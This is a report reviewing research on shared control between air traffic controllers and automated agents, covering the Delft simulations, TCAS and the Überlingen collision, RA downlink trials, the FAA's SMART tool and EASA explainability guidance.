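All six controllers said they had paid less attention to blue aircraft, even though they remained responsible for them. The one short-term conflict between a green and a blue aircraft surprised its controller, who said the blue one had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft". At the end, however, the controllers could estimate the share of flight time they had delegated with an error of no more than eight percentage points.

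The colour itself may have contributed. On Maastricht's real screens, blue marks aircraft that are in a controller's area but under someone else's control, so these controllers had years of practice leaving blue aircraft alone. That habit is good when another person is watching the aircraft, but in this simulation the automation left every conflict between a blue and a green aircraft to the controller.

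Another Delft experiment, reported in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, suggests why this matters when a controller takes over. Ten controllers looked for conflicts in still pictures of traffic, and then one or two new blue aircraft appeared. The time they needed depended mostly on how many aircraft were new to them, and less on the total. A controller who takes back six neglected aircraft may therefore have to assess all six as if they were new, even if they have been on the screen for ten minutes.

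### Conflicts between owners

The thesis then compared two allocation rules with 14 Maastricht controllers, who each worked the same 25 minutes of Brussels traffic twice. Under the flow rule, the automation handled aircraft that would change level by less than 5,000 feet, plus arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. Under the interaction rule, the researchers simulated every flight in advance, looked up to eight minutes ahead for pairs that might pass within 10 miles, and assigned both aircraft in each pair to the same owner. Both rules were meant to split the traffic about equally. This time the owners were fixed, so controllers could not take over a blue aircraft.

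| Outcome | Flow rule | Interaction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that controllers checked for separation | Mostly one green and one blue aircraft | More evenly divided between mixed pairs and pairs of green aircraft |
| Alerts for a loss of separation within two minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Where controllers looked | Attention spread over both colours | Attention more clearly on green aircraft |
| Controllers' opinions | 5 of 14 disliked it a great deal | Nobody disliked it a great deal |

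Most of the eight alerts came from the same situation, repeated with different controllers, so the difference in alerts is less decisive than it looks. The automation brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than a human controller would, into the path of a westbound green aircraft. Neighbouring control centres have a standing agreement about where those arrivals must reach their exit level, and the automation did not follow it. Building that agreement into the automation might have prevented most of the alerts under either rule.

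Workload differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when the controller happened to have 63% of the aircraft under the flow rule and 46% under the interaction rule. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that separating the owners' traffic reduces workload by itself. The effect of separation on awareness is also uncertain, because eye tracking records where people looked and not what they understood.

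When the automation detected a mixed conflict that it would not solve, it added the pair of aircraft to the tool controllers already used for measuring separation, up to eight minutes ahead. Controllers appreciated this, but they wanted to be able to dismiss warnings they had dealt with, and they were annoyed when the automation removed pairs they had added themselves. One controller suggested colouring each pair to show who had to solve it, a simple way to prevent the controller and the automation from both acting or both waiting.

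The controllers also wanted to nudge the automation, for instance by asking it to start a planned descent early. Without that option, they had to turn a green aircraft out of the way of a blue one that was about to descend anyway. Interrupting an agent is a poor way to get it to act sooner on a plan the controller already agrees with.

In one unplanned event, a blue aircraft failed to carry out a climb, and a yellow warning appeared in its label. Most controllers were surprised and could not tell at once whether the automation, the pilot or the simulator was at fault. The study did not measure their responses, but the same confusion could plausibly arise in a real sector. To prevent it, the display would need to show what the agent sent, whether the pilot acknowledged it and what the aircraft is doing.

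### Maastricht's ARGOS programme

ARGOS, Maastricht's planned system, combines these arrangements in stages. At level 1, it suggests a plan for every flight and, where data link allows, carries out the plans the controller approves. At level 2, it controls the flights allocated to it, and the controller can take any of them back. At level 3, it controls all flights but alerts the controller when one falls outside its "comfort zone". At level 4, there is no controller. The Delft experiments mainly concern level 2 and don't show whether a controller at level 3 could take back an unfamiliar flight quickly enough.

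Slides from Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre describe the idea for an early prototype, a system that could control the quiet traffic between one and three in the morning. It would send aircraft direct to their exit points, climb them as soon as possible and bring them down as late as possible. The agents in the Delft simulations followed the same rule for climbs and descents, and controllers in the six-person study said the agent's actions rarely surprised them.

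Controllers still wanted to see where each climb or descent would begin and end. "As late as possible" doesn't specify a location, because that depends on the descent rate. An aircraft flying at 8 miles a minute needs 40 miles to lose 10,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, but only 27 at 3,000. Several controllers took aircraft back as the descent approached because they did not want to wait and see where it would happen. De Rooij suggests marking the point on the radar using the predicted flight profile that some aircraft already transmit and Maastricht has recently begun to display.

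Choosing which flights to give ARGOS also remains difficult. De Rooij asked 15 controllers to rate the complexity of individual flights, and they largely agreed about which other aircraft mattered. But a model trained on traffic data explained only about 16% of the variation in their ratings. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator* (Verkade, 2026) continues this work at Delft. Until such a model improves, it would be sensible to give the automation only clearly simple flights, since a controller loses little by handling an easy flight.

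Pilots may also need to know whether the agent or a controller is in charge of their flight. A European research call on automatic air traffic control, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, raises the possibility of telling crews that an automated system is handling their flight and giving them a special way to contact a human. A controller contacted this way has to learn the agent's plan for that aircraft before changing it.

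### What the display must add

In the table, "tested" means that controllers used the feature in a simulation. None of these experiments compared the same automation with and without the feature, so none measured the feature's effect on safety.

| Plan element | Status | Evidence and remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each aircraft | Tested | Delft's colours worked as labels, but controllers neglected blue aircraft |
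| What the agent will issue next | Partly tested | NASA showed emergency headings before sending them; Delft's controllers asked for planned climbs and descents |
| When it will issue it | Inferred | NASA showed the time to loss of separation, from which controllers could work out when a clearance might go out |
| The latest moment to intervene | Inferred | It depends on the time needed to find another solution and on the pilot's response |
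| How to stop the agent, and whether it is stopped | Tested | Controllers used NASA's block; carrying it into the next sector is an untested addition |
| What the agent has handed back | Tested | NASA's yellow box showed this, but not which limit the solution had exceeded or when the automation might act again |
| Who must solve a conflict between owners | Partly tested | Delft's automation flagged conflicts it would leave to the controller; colouring them by responsibility is only a suggestion |
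| Whether the aircraft has complied | Inferred | Controllers could not immediately explain the climb that never happened |

Much of this could fit in an aircraft's label. A blue flight's label might show "250 in 3 min" for a descent to level 250, with the figure changing colour when the time to intervene is running out. An experiment could compare this label with a plain blue one. The agent would occasionally plan a descent through a green aircraft's level, and researchers would measure how many of these descents the controllers stop and how much separation remains when they do.

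## Evidence from tools in service and from accidents

Controllers already use software that predicts conflicts, and airliners carry a device that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Unlike Mallard, neither plans traffic for a whole sector. But people have relied on both for years with real aircraft, while the experiments described so far gave each controller a few hours or days with the automation.

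### How controllers learn where a tool goes wrong

For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield watched controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. They found that controllers' trust in a tool depends on the situation. Controllers learn when the tool works well and when to be careful, and they keep revising this judgement as they use it. Procter and Rouncefield call the boundaries between these situations "trust contours".

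One controller mentioned earlier estimated that at least half the conflicts shown for a climbing aircraft were never real, and another that a tool was right about 90% of the time. These are individual impressions, possibly of different tools, not measured rates. Both could be true of the same tool. If it examines 100 pairs of aircraft, of which five will conflict, and flags those five and five others, half its warnings are false, but it judges 95 of the 100 pairs correctly. Neither estimate shows how many real conflicts a tool misses, which is the more dangerous error.

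In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield describe how controllers check a doubtful output by recognising awkward cases from their own or a colleague's experience, drawing on what they know about how the tool works, and comparing it with other tools. For example, conflict detection in upper airspace uses the clearances that controllers enter. If a controller tells a crew to stop climbing at level 340 but enters 360, the tool will keep predicting a climb to 360. A controller who knows this can suspect the entry when the radar shows the aircraft levelling off. A second prediction based on the same entry would not help, because it would also be wrong.

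Much of this knowledge comes from colleagues. UK controllers work in watches, teams that share a shift pattern. One controller described observing which levels and shortcuts others used, and talking with them about why. Watches also develop different habits with the same equipment, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the United States.

Controllers learn about a tool's rare faults sooner when they tell each other about them. If a tool mishandles one conflict in 1,000 and a controller deals with 20 conflicts a shift, that controller will meet the fault about once in 50 shifts. In a watch of 20 controllers, somebody will meet it every two or three shifts and can tell the others. This works only for faults that somebody notices. Controllers soon learn to expect false warnings because they see the warning and then see that no conflict follows. If the tool misses a conflict and another clearance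 happens to separate the aircraft, nobody may notice the miss.

This difference may reconcile the fieldwork with Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, in which experienced controllers were worse at detecting a conflict that their aid had missed. The British controllers described faults they had learned to expect, while the experiment gave its participants little chance to learn their aid's faults. The fieldwork shows that controllers cross-check their tools, and how, but not how often a cross-check fails, because the observers didn't compare the tools' output with a record of what the tools had missed. A control centre could make this comparison by running a more accurate conflict search over its recorded traffic each month and counting the conflicts that the live tool missed.

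Controllers would find it harder to learn when to trust an agent than when to trust a tool that predicts conflicts. They can often see within minutes whether a predicted conflict was right, but when they replace an agent's plan with their own, they never see how the agent's plan would have turned out. A software update could also change overnight the situations in which they can trust the agent. Developers could replay recent traffic through the old and new versions and brief controllers on where their decisions differ.

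Procter and Rouncefield argue that the agent's display should help controllers judge how far to trust the agent from moment to moment, so that controllers don't have to do all the adapting themselves. Procter and Rouncefield base this on controllers' work with existing tools, and did not test such a display in the operations rooms.

### What the screens in service show

A photograph in *Trustworthy AI* shows a controller using iTEC, which combines the radar picture with conflict detection. The iTEC screen is directly in front of the controller, with supporting displays to the left. This is close to what the TAPAS controllers asked for, which was conflict information on the radar screen.

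NATS also uses iFACTS, a set of tools that predicts aircraft paths up to 18 minutes ahead, warns of possible conflicts and lets controllers test a clearance before they issue it. With this kind of tool, controllers work out how to resolve a conflict themselves.

The fieldwork therefore supports showing on a controller's ordinary display which aircraft may conflict and when. It provides no direct evidence about showing an agent's intent, because these tools have no plans of their own.

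Moving from warnings to advisories could also remove a useful check. To solve a conflict that a tool has flagged, a controller has to look at the surrounding traffic, and may notice that the warning is false or that a third aircraft matters. A controller who receives a finished solution can accept it without looking. A what-if function like the one in iFACTS would keep some of that work with the controller.

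### Practice hours and fading skill

UK controllers must spend 14 hours a month controlling traffic, and at present all of those hours give them practice. If an agent controlled much of the traffic, a controller could complete the hours while issuing few clearances.

In Delft's six-person study of shared control, controllers issued 51% of the clearances. If practice is measured by clearances issued, 14 hours of shared control would give them about seven hours of practice. If an agent left them only 10% of the clearances, they would need 140 hours in the position to get the practice they now get in 14. This measure is crude, because a controller can also practise by predicting what the agent will do. Still, the requirement would need to specify what controllers must do during their hours as well as how many they must work.

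Conflict detection is probably the skill most at risk, since existing tools already do part of it. Griffiths and colleagues linked this skill to faster and more accurate intervention when automation fails. A controller might lose some of it without noticing, because a reliable tool leaves few chances to test it.

The monthly minimum shows that regulators take fading skill seriously, but it doesn't show how quickly skill fades. The controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield observed still controlled traffic themselves, so the fieldwork could not measure the effect of years spent supervising. They rely on other studies for that concern. They suggest rotating people between roles, keeping up hands-on control, and training controllers in an agent's methods and limits.

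A centre that introduces an agent could measure the loss of skill by testing controllers before the change and every few months afterwards. They would judge whether pairs of aircraft will conflict and control a short simulation by hand. If scores fell mainly among those who supervised the agent most, that would be much better evidence than controllers' own impressions, especially if a similar group who still controlled by hand took the same tests.

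### The airborne collision avoidance system

Airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system, or ACAS. The common version is TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last defence when separation has failed or is about to fail:

1. The unit on each aircraft sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay of each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude.
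2. The unit estimates the time left by dividing the distance by the closing speed.
3. If the time is short, the pilots get a traffic advisory, which warns them about the other aircraft without telling them to manoeuvre.
4. If the danger continues, they get a resolution advisory (RA), which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one sends its crew up and the other sends its crew down.

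Despite its name, an RA is a command to pilots, unlike the advisories in earlier sections, which a controller can accept or reject. TCAS is therefore a working example of an automated agent whose instructions the controller doesn't approve and may not see.

An RA can also appear while the controller is still trying to solve the same conflict. In the earlier crossing example, aircraft A and B close at 11.3 nautical miles a minute, so they are still 6.8 miles apart 36 seconds before they would meet, well outside the 5-mile minimum.

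International procedures now require pilots to follow an RA even if it contradicts the controller. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. To follow this procedure, the controller needs to know that an RA is in progress but not why the device issued it.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M and a DHL Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen, on the German side of Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. According to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), both aircraft were at flight level 360 on crossing tracks, under the control of the Swiss provider Skyguide in Zurich. The controller was working alone and was also handling a late arrival at another workstation.

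| Time (UTC) | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive traffic advisories |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to level 350 because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent |
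| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller had given a short reason for his instruction ("crossing traffic"), while TCAS gave only a command. Flight International reported from the investigation that he then told the Tupolev's crew, about 30 seconds before the collision, that the other aircraft was at their 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was actually at about 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. Nobody can know how much the reason influenced the crew, but the case shows that a dangerous instruction can come with a true reason.

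By a rough calculation, the aircraft would have passed about 1,550 feet apart if both crews had followed their TCAS RAs. This assumes that each crew began to respond five seconds after the RA and then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet a minute, as pilots normally do for an initial RA. Each aircraft would then have moved about 775 feet in the remaining 31 seconds. The actual separation would have been somewhat smaller because the Tupolev was already starting to descend.

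Showing the RAs to the controller could not have prevented his first instruction, which he gave seven seconds before they appeared. It might have prevented the second, seven seconds after. Suppose a radar collects RAs once per rotation, every eight seconds, the system needs one second to display them, and the controller needs two seconds to notice and understand. To stop the second instruction, the radar would have to collect the RA within four seconds, and the chance of that is:

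(7 − 1 − 2) / 8 = 50%

The chance falls to a third with a 12-second rotation, and with a four-second rotation the information would always arrive in time, as long as the controller was looking at the right screen. Even then, the Tupolev's crew would have received the first instruction to descend, and somebody would have had to tell them to ignore it.

A display could have helped by showing the conflict while there was still time for a routine change of level. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on the Zurich radar that night, which suggests that the screen should make it obvious when a safety function is missing.

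The investigators attributed the collision to several failings rather than to one person or one missing message. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide received the widest criticism and accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. The investigators also found that the international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, which had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

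A second controller, a working alert or a clearer rule might each have prevented the collision. An investigation can establish the order of events and show that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how much each cause contributed or how often controllers contradict TCAS without harm. Überlingen shows that two systems meant to prevent a collision can give opposite instructions when neither has the other's plan. With much less at stake, NASA's simulated emergency headings caused similar clashes with controllers.

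### Should controllers see resolution advisories?

RA downlink automatically sends RAs to the controller's screen. EUROCONTROL began studying it in 2003 because pilots' reports could be late, incomplete or missing. Reports can be late because crews have to fly the manoeuvre first, or because another transmission may be blocking the frequency. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported its RA 23 seconds after receiving it.

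Its main benefit would be to stop controllers from giving an instruction that contradicts TCAS, an aim Kaminski-Morrow describes in an account of the EUROCONTROL work. It could also help controllers manage the rest of the sector. If aircraft A has an RA to descend, the controller can keep other traffic away from the levels below it.

Showing RAs to controllers also carries risks. The controller can't improve the RA, so an urgent signal might draw attention away from aircraft that still need help. Responsibility would be unclear if an RA appeared on the screen before the pilot had reported it. An RA also doesn't show whether the aircraft is following it. At Überlingen, the screen would have shown "climb" beside a Tupolev that was descending, and the controller might have felt obliged to intervene again. The display would have to show the aircraft's vertical movement beside the RA, and controllers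 would need a rule for what to do when the two conflict.

In November 2003, EUROCONTROL tested some of these concerns by having 30 controllers from ten European centres try an early version. Most saw clear operational benefits, according to the *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). This shows that controllers liked the idea, but a change in what they did would be stronger evidence.

EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report*, on a later experiment, found that controllers with the downlink were better at recalling RAs caused by a pilot's or controller's error. It found no sign that they fixated on the RA or became worse at separating other aircraft, which is encouraging because distraction is one of the main objections to the downlink. But better recall afterwards doesn't show that controllers would hold back a wrong instruction during an RA.

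An experiment in the busier airspace around airports was less informative because the runs with the downlink contained kinds of RA that tend to go with higher workload and poorer awareness. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that this biased the comparison against the downlink, so the results can't show whether the display itself helped or harmed.

EUROCONTROL and the British company QinetiQ also examined delays in the transmission. Their preliminary results suggest that the downlink would give controllers the information much sooner, and in time to prevent unwanted intervention in safety-critical situations. The Überlingen timings suggest a limit to that finding, because a downlink can't prevent an instruction that the controller gives before the RA is issued.

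*Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project* reports the programme's overall finding that the downlink was technically feasible and might improve safety, but there were too few data to say by how much. SESAR tested the downlink again in simulations in Langen, Germany. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) confirms that the idea was feasible, but reports no conclusive results on its contribution to safety, the best procedure or the design of the display. The researchers collected no quantitative results because they could not reproduce authentic resolution advisories with the simulator's safety tools running.

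Any such trial is difficult because RAs are rare. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* explains that controllers usually solve a simulated conflict before TCAS would act, so researchers had to include an unrealistic number of RAs. A controller who expects several in an afternoon is probably better prepared than one handling their first in years. Experiments with faulty automation have the same problem.

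A study of real traffic would avoid this problem, but collecting enough cases would take a long time. Several centres could record every RA, when it reached the controller, and any clearance issued to the same aircraft in the next 30 seconds. It would be fairly strong evidence of a benefit if centres with the downlink issued fewer contradictory clearances than similar centres without it. Researchers would have to include encounters that ended safely, because there are far too few accidents to study alone.

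Controllers still learn of a resolution advisory (RA) mainly from the pilot's radio report. Some centres also display RAs automatically, but SESAR describes this as a complement to the report, and the trials did not produce an agreed design. The strongest lesson for automated tactical agents is that the controller needs to know immediately when an agent has sent an instruction straight to an aircraft. The procedure must also already specify which instruction the pilot follows if the agent's conflicts with the controller's, and neither requirement depends on a long explanation.

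### The FAA's SMART system

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI-supported system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. SMART plans traffic flows and does not separate aircraft, although some critics described it as an AI air traffic control system.

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a "planning layer" alongside existing equipment. The system uses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other data to predict where demand will cause problems, ideally before flights depart. The "potential conflicts" mentioned in the document are clashes between schedules, routes and capacity, not predicted breaches of the separation minimum. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

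The contract also links SMART to flow management. The US Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as part of a purchase from the company Air Space Intelligence that includes new software for the FAA's national command center, which balances traffic demand against capacity. In April, before the launch, Nick Daniels, president of the US controllers' union, described the same division of labour: "Humans will separate airplanes" (AVweb, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*).

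A recommendation goes from FAA specialists in Washington to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia, and then to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on it (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). The FAA's description mentions a shared view of the traffic and better awareness for controllers, but no clearances or conflict advisories on the radar screen. A tactical controller may therefore see only the result, such as a flight that arrives on a different route.

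The critics' main concerns were testing, training and consultation. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had learned that controllers had no part in the system's design and received no training before its launch. He wanted it suspended at least until controllers had given feedback and independently verified stress tests had shown it to be safe. The FAA replied that its staff review every recommendation (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). By early October, a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of Beyer's worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

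More than two dozen lawmakers then asked the FAA to pause the system, writing that they had "not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports" (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before national use.

On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, notes that the announcement didn't include answers to the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. If the 90-day evaluation began at launch, it had 40 days left.

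The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is three to four flights a day, and 30 hours of flying time in total. The savings are estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same flights on their original routes. A better test would switch the recommendations on and off on comparable days and count delays to every flight, including those that SMART did not reroute.

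None of this is evidence about how a controller would work with an automated tactical agent, but SMART could still affect what controllers need to know about a flight. A controller who doesn't know that a longer route avoids congestion might offer the crew a shortcut, which is normally good service, and send the aircraft back towards it. A short note in the aircraft's label, such as "rerouted: storms", could prevent that.

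## What regulators and controllers' associations ask for

Regulators have published detailed guidance on how AI systems should provide explanations to their users, but little of it is binding yet in air traffic control. The fullest guidance is a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which sets numbered objectives for developers seeking approval for a system. Some of these objectives are consistent with the experiments described earlier, others go beyond the evidence, and a few conflict with one another.

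### From guidance to regulation

EASA had more to build on for cockpit design than for control-room equipment. Its certification rules for large aeroplanes already require designers to prevent crew errors and to help crews manage the errors that still occur. The EU regulation on air traffic management covers fatigue, stress and rosters, but EASA found nothing in it that made human factors part of equipment design. Service providers must assess the safety of any change, including its human side, which is different from checking whether a display is easy to use.

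The 2024 paper dealt mainly with systems that learn from labelled examples, so it also left out most of the agents described here, including rule-based agents such as Mallard and Hawk and agents that learn by trial and error. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds both kinds, along with systems whose human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

Meanwhile EASA has begun to write binding rules. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability and human oversight among their elements. The specifications are general, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA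 planned to issue it in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March, and that as of 10 September EASA had neither responded to them nor issued the second proposal.

A developer can use the 2024 objectives to prepare for approval, but meeting them does not guarantee it. EASA also said it would at first refuse machine-learning components at the two most demanding software assurance levels. An agent whose mistakes could cause a collision might well fall under one of those levels.

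### Levels of authority

EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have. The table's last column is inferred from the description of Maastricht's ARGOS, whose stages are numbered differently.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Nearest ARGOS stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The controller, with better information | A conflict probe that uses AI to predict climbs | None |
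| 1B, assistance | The controller, with the system's advice | An improved landing sequence | Level 1, with clearances by voice |
| 2A, cooperation | Both, under a fixed division of tasks; the controller can override | Conflict detection and resolution | Level 1 with data link, and level 2 |
| 2B, collaboration | Both, and they can negotiate and reassign tasks | A virtual co-pilot | None |
| 3A, advanced automation | The system; a remote human can override | One person managing several drones | Level 3 |
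| 3B, advanced automation | The system alone | Fully autonomous sector control | Level 4 |

Small design choices can move a system between levels. If a controller approves an advisory and reads it to the pilot, the system is at Level 1, because the human carries out every action. If the software transmits the approved clearance instead, the system is arguably at Level 2, where more of EASA's objectives apply, even though the controller may have seen the same screen in both cases.

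*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* places Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because they can choose and carry out actions with varying degrees of human override. It also predicts that the UK regulator's guidance will follow EASA's. The boundary between the two levels affects accountability as well as the display. EASA considers that accountability stays with the human user at Levels 1 and 2, as it does today, but has no settled answer for Level 3.

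### What counts as an explanation

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI system produces its results, with the right detail and at the right time. It distinguishes development explainability, for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators who need to know how the model works internally, from operational explainability, for users such as controllers who need information suited to their task. This distinction agrees with what controllers and flow managers said in TAPAS about leaving the algorithm's steps to training and certification.

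EASA's definition is a poor fit for the information controllers valued most, the expected separation at the closest point of approach (CPA). That figure describes the effect of a clearance, not how the agent arrived at it. But EASA also calls an explanation relevant if the user can judge from it whether a decision is appropriate, and by that test the expected separation is one of the best explanations available. A developer who followed only the definition could display the agent's reasoning in detail and omit the expected separation.

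EASA suggests six kinds of content for an explanation. For the 15° turn in the crossing conflict, they would be:

- the goal, which is to keep A at least 5 miles from B
- the assumptions and context behind the agent's training
- the steps that led to the turn, or the weight of each factor
- the traffic the agent considered
- any trade-off, such as a longer route in return for fewer instructions
- the source of the data, such as radar or the aircraft's own broadcast

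At the reading speed used earlier, eight words on each of the six items in EASA's list would take 12 seconds to read. EASA offers the list as an example and doesn't require all six. Experiments give some support for showing the data source, since comparing two sources helped participants at Delft diagnose a false position, but less for showing factor weights. Fennedy and colleagues describe a second part of ARTIMATION, in which three methods showed controllers which factors had lengthened or shortened a predicted take-off delay. Controllers preferred one of the methods but criticised all three because the displays did not make clear why the chosen factors mattered for their work.

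EASA sensibly asks for short explanations when time is critical and allows more detailed ones when workload is low. It warns that a long explanation has a "significant cognitive cost". It also expects novices to need more detail than experts, which matches the preferences reported in ARTIMATION.

EASA's advice about trust is harder to defend. It reasons that users may accept less detail from a system they trust and ask for more when their trust is low. In the interviews described earlier, though, most controllers saw no use for an explanation from a new system they distrusted. Showing less detail as trust grows is riskier, because it would remove evidence of errors just when over-trust became likely. Gegoff's experiment suggests that keeping the detail would not be enough to solve this problem either.

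EASA recognises that explanations shouldn't always raise trust, since one that reveals a malfunction ought to lower it. It also calls explanation only one of several influences on trust, alongside the system's record and the user's training. An experiment by Pushparaj and colleagues, cited by Fennedy and colleagues, justifies this caution. Explanations affected controllers' trust and brain activity, but there was no evidence that they answered the controllers' questions.

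### Explaining without distracting

Developers must decide when each explanation becomes available, and users must be able to ask for more. EASA wants information to come before an action that affects the operation, especially a short-term, tactical one. It also says that in a time-critical situation there is "no need or benefit" in explaining in real time. A turn to avoid a conflict two minutes away is both tactical and urgent, so EASA's advice appears to contradict itself.

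Separating intent from rationale removes most of the contradiction. The display can show "A right 15°" before the agent acts and give the reasons afterwards. EASA uses "information" and "explanation" almost interchangeably in this passage, so a developer could easily miss the distinction. EASA also counts what users learn in training as explanation, because they can later use it to interpret the agent without reading anything.

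For closer forms of teaming, EASA wants the system to detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations, propose something better and leave enough time to carry it out. This objective is harder to reconcile with the duty not to distract. Stepping in could prevent an accident if the controller has overlooked an aircraft, but it could also interrupt a controller who has a sound plan that the system has no record of, as NASA's emergency headings did. One suggested clue to a poor decision is stress in the user's voice, but that may only mean that the sector is busy. A prediction that the controller's own clearance will breach the separation minimum would be a much stronger reason to interrupt.

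Shared awareness creates another conflict. EASA wants the picture shared by user and system to reflect the user's own, and wants the system to change its picture when the user asks. Suppose the controller believes aircraft B is at level 340 when it is at 360. If the agent changes its picture to match, it can no longer warn about B. The agent should be able to record what the controller thinks, and any plan missing from its data, without overwriting the radar's measurement. The display could then show the disagreement.

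EASA gives the more practical example of a failed transmitter. An agent that issues clearances by voice should be able to detect that its messages aren't reaching aircraft, report the cause, propose a response and list the services that will be lost. Such a diagnosis would have helped Delft's controllers when the climb didn't happen.

### Time for a veto

At Level 2, the user must be able to override the system at any time. For cooperation, EASA adds that feedback must come early enough for the user to check or veto any decision. It compares this to the two-person checks common in aviation, which catch errors and keep the second person informed.

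EASA gives no number of seconds, and a single number would not suit every conflict. A requirement could instead state what must still be possible after a veto. In the crossing, suppose the controller takes 15 seconds to notice and veto the agent's turn, 30 seconds to choose another solution, and the pilot takes 30 seconds to respond. Suppose also that the replacement must need a turn of no more than 30°. A 30° turn is enough until about 102 seconds before the aircraft would meet, so the agent must announce its clearance at least:

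102 + 15 + 30 + 30 = 177 seconds before they would meet

An agent that announced the turn two minutes ahead would have a working veto button but fail this requirement.

### American guidance and the problem of supervision

In the United States, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) addresses AI in FAA systems that support safety-critical work. It covers both air traffic control and traffic flow, the field of the FAA's SMART tool.

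Procter and Rouncefield cite this guidance and Barry Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) for the warning that controllers may lose skills if they only supervise. Neither explanations nor a right to override will prevent that, so approval of a supervised agent would need to require controllers to practise those skills.

Controllers' associations go further in defending the controller's role. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) argues that AI can "complement, but not replace, human expertise" because controllers interpret traffic in light of pilots' intentions, weather, airport constraints, equipment failures and emergencies. In a review of its automation policies, IFATCA also wants the benefits of automation while safeguarding the controller's central role. The US controllers' union took a similar position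 before the launch of SMART.

Part of this argument depends on the agent lacking information about weather and airport constraints, and it will weaken as agents receive more of that data. The need to handle a pilot's hesitant reply or an unfamiliar emergency is a better reason for keeping a person involved. Either way, the position is incompatible with EASA's Level 3B, where no controller remains.

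### Responsibility for advice followed or refused

For controllers' associations, the unresolved issue is who is responsible for the result. IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management* describes "the failure to address issues of liability and responsibility" as perhaps the largest omission in the debate. It notes that an earlier European project, ALIAS, looked into liability, and it regards NPA 2025-07 as a first approach to the issue for air traffic management. IFATCA's professional and legal committee took up the subject in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). A separate working group on human-machine systems has drafted guidance, according to the *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026).

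EASA's position for Levels 1 and 2 is that the user remains accountable whether they follow an advisory or refuse it. This looks less fair in light of the NASA and Delft simulations, where controllers would have had to answer for decisions that were hard for them to check.

Accountability can also give controllers a reason to accept doubtful advice, if they expect more blame for refusing advice than for following it. If a controller refuses sound advice and aircraft then lose separation, the record will show that the system had recommended a safe action, whereas a controller who follows faulty advice can point out that the approved system recommended it. An inquiry into either case should therefore examine what the display showed and how long the controller had to act on it, as well as whether the advice was right.

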